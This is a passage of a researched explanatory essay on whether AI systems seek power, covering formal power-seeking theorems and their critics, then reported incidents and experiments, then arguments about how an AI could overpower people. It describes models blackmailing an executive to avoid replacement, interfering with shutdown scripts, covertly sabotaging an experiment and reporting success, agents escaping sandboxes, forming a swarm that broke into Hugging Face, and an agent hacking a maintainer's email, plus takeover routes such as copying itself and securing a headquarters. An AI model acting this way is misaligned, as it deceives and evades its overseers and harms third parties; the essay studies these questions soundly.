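The theorem doesn't need random draws. For any ten different rewards, a tenth of the ways to assign them to the ten states put the highest reward on shutdown, and the other nine tenths put it on another state. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an option, they mean that, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour that option as favour the alternative.

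The vote comes out this way only if the environment has a certain symmetry. The long-run outcomes available after one choice must include a copy of those available after the other, made by swapping pairs of states. Neither set may share states with the machine's remaining options. The toy case meets both conditions, since swapping the shutdown state with any of the nine others produces the copy. One such swap guarantees only that staying on does at least as well as shutdown in the vote. The figure is 90 per cent because there are nine possible swaps.

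The video game Pac-Man has a similar structure. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen for ever, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that under most reward functions it is best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's real scoring.

This doesn't follow from the definition of power alone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action that leads to less power is optimal twice as often, because gaining power can be a detour.

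Turner and colleagues acknowledge that no real system is optimal. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to decision rules that need only be retargetable, which roughly means that a change to the reward function can redirect them from one outcome to another. A machine that picks at random among all the outcomes it finds good enough is far from optimal, but in the toy case it would still stay on 90 per cent of the time, because it treats the ten states alike and follows the rewards. The result doesn't apply to a machine with a fixed rule of stopping when told, which would stop under any reward function. Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that advanced reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, would produce power-seeking for most settings of the reward function. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes this speculation in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*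 (2024) and points out that it goes well beyond what they proved.

### What the count leaves out

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, an assumption many critics would dispute. He then proves that in a one-off decision between any two acts, such a machine is equally likely to prefer either. The toy case gives a figure of 90 per cent because it includes a second decision, in which a machine that stays on can choose among nine outcomes. If a lottery picked the outcome instead, the machine would have to compare shutdown with the average of the nine rewards, and it would prefer shutdown half the time if the rewards were spread evenly around their mean.

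When later choices do exist, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more of them and towards acts that leave less to chance. Neither is the same as a bias towards survival. He imagines a machine that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, a machine with random desires that plans ahead and sticks to its plan is much more likely to play, because most of the available plans begin that way. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would give a machine more later choices, since other thinking agents tend to force more decisions on it.

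Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one divides outcomes into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can never leave once it enters. In the toy case, a Dreamland of twenty states would contain the best outcome about 69 per cent of the time (20 cases out of 29). If that prediction is sound, developers could make most machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If it isn't, because a sophisticated machine would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too. This is a good objection to treating the 90 per cent as a forecast. The nine outcomes of staying on might also be nearly equal in value, and if they were exactly equal, the chance that staying on is better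 than shutdown would fall to 50 per cent.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power in a way that may avoid the problem. One position gives more power than another if it offers every prospect that the other does and at least one more, where a prospect is a full list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Survival roughly meets this standard when compared with destruction, because a machine that is still running can usually produce the same outcomes as if it had been destroyed by doing nothing. Staying on also seems to offer more than Dreamland, where the machine would count sheep, because it can do that while it is on.

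Tarsney proves that a machine with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose a position with more power than one with less. If the set of prospects available from the more powerful position extends beyond the other set in every direction, as it might after a gain in money or computing power, the machine is almost certain to choose that position and will run some risk to get it.

But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then the ranking often gives no answer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the machine can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1 in 4, with the rest at 1 in 12 each. A machine that only wants to avoid one outcome would prefer the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. A machine that only wants to reach one outcome would prefer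 the second, where its chance is 1 in 4 rather than 1 in 9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict such choices without information about the machine's goals.

### From useful to worth pursuing

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom reasons that because certain things would help with most goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow rejects this step for much the same reason that Grace gave with her example of romance. He writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

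Some people reply that acquiring resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so people who know nothing about the machine's desires can't know that the downsides are small. This answer works for downsides like boredom or lost time, but less well for the risk of failure, because greater ability reduces that risk whatever the machine wants.

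Thorstad rejects a stronger premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that many intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He doesn't claim to have refuted the premise, but he argues that the theorems fail to establish it, because an agent can have some reason to keep its options open without having enough reason to disempower everyone. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

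*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends the criticism to informal arguments from misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would hardly lead it to take over the world. These arguments work only if the machine gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or values something else so highly that nothing outweighs it. The bottle maximiser is defined as a machine of the second kind, so the dispute is about how likely training is to produce one.

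Tarsney's results are most informative about machines that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. A machine with such power could achieve almost anything it could achieve from any other position, so trade-offs between different kinds of power hardly matter. Most machines that maximise expected value would have reason to seek it, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may predict relatively little in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can come close to absolute power.

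Even absolute power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings by speaking up. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not formally understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower others. Their suggestion that optimal machines would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others is a conjecture, and their theorems all model a single agent.

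Two other papers challenge earlier steps in the argument for the convergence thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow had found desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of two existing accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, supports the conclusion that superintelligent machines would be dangerous.

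### Goals that come from training

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose reward functions at random, but add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad illustrates why it matters how values are chosen with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber. If blackmail and murder were also options, most rearrangements of his values would favour some crime, but he would hardly be more likely to commit one. Similarly, a machine that accepts shutdown need not be a lucky exception if its training reliably taught it to.

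This seems right, so the 90 per cent in the toy case is not an estimate of how likely a real system is to resist shutdown. Thorstad's evidence that training will go well is weaker. He put Russell's cancer example to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to give everyone tumours and offered sensible moral reasons. But a system that only pretended to share human values would presumably give the same answer. Thorstad's 2024 paper also leaves room for an argument like Russell's reply to Brooks, that a machine might understand morality without being motivated by it.

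Non-random goals can also make resistance more likely. The developers of the battery-research system reward it for finding a material, which it can't do while it is off. Its reward function therefore favours staying on, regardless of how many other reward functions would do the same. The same is true of most rewards for finishing long tasks. Developers can also reward a system for stopping on request, but theorems about most reward functions can't show which reward would determine the system's behaviour when the two conflict.

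Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real systems will be random or nearly random, and he is unsure how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of them. But he writes that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". He would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and would suffer badly if it failed. Calculating that likelihood would require well-founded assumptions about which goals its training is likely to produce.

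## How present AI systems act when something blocks them

Experiments and accidents now provide some evidence about the goals that training produces. Suppose the engineer in the battery laboratory freezes the system's budget. The system might charge its next experiment to another account, which would break a rule but leave the engineer free to switch it off. Or it might hide the spending, or threaten to reveal something embarrassing about the engineer, so that the engineer couldn't or wouldn't switch it off. Only the second kind of response would be acting against a person, which is closer to what people fear from a superintelligence. Most of the evidence for that kind comes from invented scenarios.

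### Models facing replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews its design. Each model had an ordinary business task and access to the emails of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Others leaked company secrets in a related scenario. Directly instructing the models not to do such things reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

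Anthropic had run an earlier version of the test before releasing its model Claude Opus 4. Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail* quotes the company's explanation that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that it chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs, even when the researchers told it that the new model had similar values. This result is awkward for the standard argument about shutdown, because a machine that cared only about its goals would have little reason to fight a successor that shared them.

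Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's researchers thought the similar results across developers pointed to a fundamental risk from language models that act as agents. They also stressed that they had deliberately limited the models' choices and had seen nothing similar in real use. It is hard to say whether the artificial setup raised or lowered the rates. Chin notes that Claude blackmailed far more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test.

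Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of runs of the original test, but that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. In the longer technical version, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the blackmail to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools. They think that when Claude had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs tend to in such stories. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

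If this explanation is right, the experiment is weaker evidence for instrumental reasoning than it first seemed, because a model can copy a fictional villain without reasoning that it can't finish its task once it is switched off. But a capable system imitating a villain could do as much damage as one with a villain's goals.

A perfect score on a famous test doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the AI's ethical reasons to the examples reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like those in the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in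 unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of the 2025 scenarios, every model clearly refused to leak files to a competitor. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

In one scenario that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues wrote for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), an AI agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's capacity for introspection. The project lead has overruled the agent and restricted where it can post. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, reasoned that if it openly cancelled the experiment, the team would notice and probably restart it. It secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the lead asked pointed questions.

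Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. The other eleven models interfered covertly once in 220 runs, but all of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in two. Both kinds of interference are disobedience, but covert interference is also an action against the lead, because the lead can't reverse a change that was hidden. The rates are a poor guide to how often models would interfere elsewhere, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario to particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

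### Models told to shut down

The safety group Palisade Research ran a simpler experiment in 2025. A model solved a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it learned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. It could accept the shutdown and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown script. Chin reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

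Critics replied that the models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, without being told which took priority. Palisade therefore rewrote the instructions to put accepting shutdown above everything else. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, this mostly reduced resistance, but the resistance rate of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93 to 97 per cent.

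Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote their own clarified instructions, and resistance disappeared in the models they tested. The models also always complied when the researchers moved the shutdown to after the answers had been handed in. A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, then tried Palisade's original instruction to allow the shutdown and DeepMind's wording on OpenAI's o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction, the model resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. With DeepMind's wording, it never resisted. A hundred runs without resistance are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, but that is still clearly lower than 15 per cent.

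Ambiguous instructions therefore explain o4-mini's behaviour well but Grok 4's badly. Palisade prefers an explanation that covers both, suggesting that reinforcement learning teaches some models to put finishing a task above following instructions. On this account, a model resists shutdown much as Omohundro's chess robot does, because being shut down would stop its work. It doesn't need any desire to survive, and developers can reduce the resistance by making compliance part of the task.

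In Palisade's tests, models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. If they resisted only to finish their maths problems, this shouldn't have mattered, because the problems would be left unfinished either way. Perhaps some models have a weak preference for continuing to exist. But a warning about permanent deletion also sounds like science fiction, and might simply prompt a model to act like a fictional AI.

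*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for a preference for self-preservation without giving the model a task that shutdown would interrupt. It asks a model whether a new system should replace an existing one, with the model playing the existing system in one version and the new system in the other. An impartial adviser would give the same recommendation both times. The bias was strongest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2 per cent, which suggests that self-interest matters most when the decision is close.

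The wording of the goal also matters. In a 2024 test by the evaluation group Apollo Research, which Chin also describes, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of runs when it was strongly instructed to pursue a goal, and in less than 1 per cent when it wasn't. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts didn't stress the goal, and that companies hardly ever use prompts that do. But the same article describes experiments by the computer scientist Dawn Song's team in which Gemini 3 Flash, without any such language in its prompts, disabled a shutdown mechanism to protect another AI it had worked well with. Protecting another system doesn't help a model finish its own work, so task completion can't fully explain that result.

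### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, and the models had weaker safeguards than its public products. To solve each task, an agent had to obtain a hidden answer by exploiting a flaw in a program. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may have had no solution.

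The trouble had begun during training in May and June, when agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July didn't grasp its significance. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' message board. By 8 July, agents stuck on the tasks had set up a new one.

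They then looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring finally raised an alarm on 19 July. The independent evaluator METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

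The agents had a modest aim, which Hugging Face described as cheating the evaluation by stealing the solutions, in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but many carried on because they had read that the grader also checked whether an agent had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the extra intrusions did not improve the agents' scores.

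Agents working for test scores still pursued several of the usual instrumental goals. They divided up the work and traded expertise. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and passwords that might be useful to the group, which they sometimes called a "swarm".

The agents didn't all behave alike. Some read the message board, concluded that the others were doing something unethical, and left. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent recognised that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's system and paused, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. While the group was breaking into a company's servers, one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but raised the concern that this would be manipulative, and another agent rejected the idea. Adrien Carreira of Hugging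 Face told Fortune (2026) that an agent had sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulated the effect, and concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things".

### Real websites and a weakened sandbox

Anthropic disclosed milder incidents in October 2026. It attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one evaluation, a Claude model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and ended up running commands on the university's server to complete its calculations. In two other cases, a model obtained public data without paying the fee. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic considered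 the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House. Anthropic also cut off internet access during its internal evaluations.

Some of the incidents look more like blunders than attempts to overcome an obstacle. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was inventing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic didn't discover the incident for more than two months.

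In an assessment of earlier and more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found two recurring problems. Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. An agent that mistakenly thinks it is in an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. That mistake doesn't excuse the agents at Hugging Face, because some of them wrote that they were attacking a real company.

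Anthropic has since measured similar behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so a well-behaved model would fail them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1 per cent.

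This is a large improvement, and the models were also becoming more capable, so greater ability doesn't automatically bring more rule-breaking. But 3.1 per cent is still more than 50 scenarios, and a company may run millions of tasks. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better recognition of tests. The scenarios measure whether a model stays inside a boundary, but they don't measure how it would treat a person who enforced one.

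### When a person is the obstacle

Field recounts a case that Christiano described in Toronto, from a safety evaluation of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. In Christiano's words, it "ran into humans as an obstacle" when a maintainer blocked it. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, posed as a user of the software under a second identity to argue that its request was reasonable, and broke into the maintainer's email.

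Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside any test. A volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code.

Both cases involve a single agent trying to get one piece of code accepted, which is very far from a takeover. But they suggest that a system may act against a person just because that person's decision is the only thing keeping it from finishing its task, even if it has no grand plan and nothing threatens its existence.

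### Poor security or an early form of takeover

Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face had the basic features of a takeover attempt. The main things missing were an ambition to take full control and a view of humans as obstacles.

Others see a more ordinary failure. In a Gulf News article, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because training had rewarded them for it. He calls the test environments' security extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher at SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, considers the attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

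OpenAI's findings support much of this. The company believes the forbidden communication grew out of training in which agents could delegate work to each other, and it found that training had also reinforced some complex forms of cheating. Its standard monitoring, which was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar weakness on a smaller scale. In the company's recent internal evaluations, models used badly configured sandboxes but did not compromise any outside systems.

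But nobody at OpenAI wanted the training to have this effect. If agents attack another company by doing exactly what training rewarded, they are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Some of the agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, so they weren't simply confused about their instructions. Misra and Christiano could agree on all of this and still disagree about what more capable agents would do.

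If Misra and Guerrero-Saade are right, the behaviour should end when the task ends, and it should largely disappear once developers secure their systems, reward agents for giving up on impossible tasks and tell them clearly when to stop. The hundredfold fall, the DeepMind team's shutdown results and the Mythos figures all support this view. But these remedies would have to work in situations that developers had not anticipated, and the history of the blackmail test shows that success in one scenario may not carry over to others.

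Christiano's reading would gain support if agents kept gathering access after finishing their tasks, or gave up points on a test to keep that access. It would gain more if they began to mislead or disable the people able to stop them. Some agents at Hugging Face collected access with no clear use for their own tasks, which gives the reading slight support. Independent evidence on the most worrying episode, the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, is limited because it happened after the period that outside reviewers were asked to examine. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

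The evidence so far fits Misra's account of the cause better than any account in which present systems want power or survival for its own sake. It is less reassuring about how these systems treat people who block them. For most of the attack on Hugging Face, nobody was trying to stop the agents, so they had little reason to act against anyone. In the British evaluation, a maintainer did get in the way, and the agent lied to him and broke into his email for the sake of a test.

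An experiment could distinguish the two readings more clearly by giving an agent an impossible task, explicit permission to give up, and a supervisor it could mislead. If the agent deceived the supervisor only while the task was running, better instructions and rewards might be enough to stop the deception. Deception that continued after the task ended would be much harder to explain as too much zeal for the task.

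## How far superior ability overcomes a larger opponent

A machine that set out to overpower people would start with very little. People number about eight billion and own the power stations, the chip factories and the weapons. Bostrom thinks machines could win anyway because he expects a superintelligence to be far cleverer than people. Karnofsky thinks machines could win by sheer numbers, even if none of them was cleverer than a good engineer.

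### Winning by being cleverer

Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) summarises the "cognitive superpowers" of a machine described in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The machine could design better AI, break into computers around the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, and develop cheap weapons that overpower armies. It would also plan well enough not to attempt a takeover that people might detect and stop. Success in one area would help in the others, since the machine could buy computers with the money it made, and a better AI could make more money.

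Bostrom calls a lead large enough for a machine to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. The size of a lead depends heavily on the speed of progress. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of its closest competitor. If the ability of AI systems doubles every two years, the leader's system is about 19 per cent better, since 2 to the power of 6/24 is roughly 1.19. If ability doubles every month, the leader's system is 64 times better. Bostrom therefore thinks a single winner is much more likely if progress is very fast. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody knows how to measure such doublings or how many would be enough for world domination.

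Sceptics often ask how exactly the machine would win. AISafety.info, an introductory website, compares this to asking how Magnus Carlsen, the top chess player, will beat an amateur. Anyone can predict that Carlsen will win, but reliably predicting his moves requires being as good as he is. The site adds that this reasoning works only when there are so many possible strategies that a better player can find surprisingly good ones. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a genius can only draw against a careful child. According to the site, the real world is easily complex enough, and few critics would disagree. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* faults Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving several premises undefended, but accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone.

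The comparison with Carlsen leaves out that both chess players start with the same pieces and that thousands of earlier games show how good he is. A machine facing humanity would start with far fewer resources, and there are no earlier contests to show how good it is.

### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so once the developers finish training it, they can use the same computers to run a very large number of copies.

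He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such an AI might need. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. At about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year, that is roughly 300 million years, or enough to run 300 million copies for one year each. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

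The figure of 10³⁰ was a projection for around 2036. With 5 × 10²⁶, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025, the same calculation gives only about 160,000 copies running for a year, comparable to the staff of one large technology company. But 10¹⁴ operations per second may be far more than present designs need. A language model that uses 100 billion of its internal numbers for each word fragment needs about 200 billion operations per fragment. If ten fragments a second counts as a human pace of work, one copy needs 2 × 10¹² operations per second, and the same amount of computation would run about 8 million copies for a year. Both results assume that the copies can do a person's job and that the chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it.

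Eight million skilled workers who never sleep would be formidable, but humans would still outnumber them, so Karnofsky's argument depends on the number of copies growing. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the same chips. Going from 160,000 copies to 300 million takes about eleven doublings, which would take less than a year at one doubling a month but more than a decade at one a year. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) adds that copies need no hiring or training, and that when one of them learns a skill, the others can have it almost immediately.

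Karnofsky thinks people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the machines but would not save people. The machines would need a headquarters where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might pay, threaten or persuade people to rent one for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to work normally. In time the headquarters might become strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. He also thinks the danger would remain if only a few human-level systems were allowed, and quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could make money, rent idle computers and multiply.

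The weakest part of the argument is its assumption, which Karnofsky states at the start, that the machines would act together. He uses it to dismiss the hope that AI systems belonging to different companies would balance each other, since if they all cooperate, only their total strength compared with that of people matters. But 300 million AI workers with different aims would not act as a single force. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to work alone organised themselves into a large group, which supports him, but some objected to what the group was doing and left. A few such defectors could ruin a secret plan by telling people about it.

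### Blind spots in Go

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, later beat KataGo, a program even stronger than AlphaGo.

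Pelrine learned the winning strategy from an adversary, a program that Wang, Gleave and colleagues had trained solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

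The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary is otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, a collection of game records from the project, includes two wins over it by Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, whom KataGo would easily beat.

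After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. In another series, he won 14 of 15 games, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Other players have since used the adversary's trick against several other leading Go programs.

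KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such games to its training. This made the program almost immune to the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary and won 47 per cent of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More training on such positions.** A new adversary won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a completely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It won 91 per cent of games against an earlier version that examined 512 positions per move.
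- **An arms race.** The researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent at 512 positions but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
- **A different type of neural network.** The new program lost 78 per cent of games at 65,536 positions per move to a retrained version of the original adversary.

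These results show that greater ability does not guarantee victory. Anyone who had used the reasoning about Carlsen to bet on KataGo would have lost 14 out of 15 bets. The results also show that a very capable system can have a weakness that a beginner could easily learn to avoid, and that fixing the known version may leave other versions exploitable.

But the Go attackers had the unusual advantage of playing as many games as they liked against a copy of their opponent that never learned from its defeats. In the arms race, finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Either side might get the same chance to practise in a conflict between people and a superintelligence. People might get it if they had a copy of the machine to study. The machine might get it because it could buy the same security software that a bank uses and practise breaking it in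 private, though practising against a whole government would be much harder.

### Skill against material in chess

Chess gives a better measure of how much skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start without some pieces, which is called giving odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against the chess engine Stockfish while it gave odds. The blogger estimates their own rating at about 1100, far below a master's 2200, and puts Stockfish's at 3549.

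Chess ratings are designed so that every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. A gap of 2,449 points therefore means odds of about 1.3 million to one (10 to the power of 2,449/400). titotal won nine games out of ten with an extra queen and broke about even with two extra bishops, but needed about fifty games to win one with an extra rook.

titotal's method was to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, a player with an extra queen begins with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. After both sides have lost all their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and the program has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

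Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will play well, so it has no special skill at tricking weak players when it is behind. Volunteers have built versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for playing with missing pieces. These versions learn from games against networks that imitate human players, and they avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman (2025), reports their results in fast games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Nakamura lost 14–2 when the program started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. When it started without its queen, he drew a match of even faster games.

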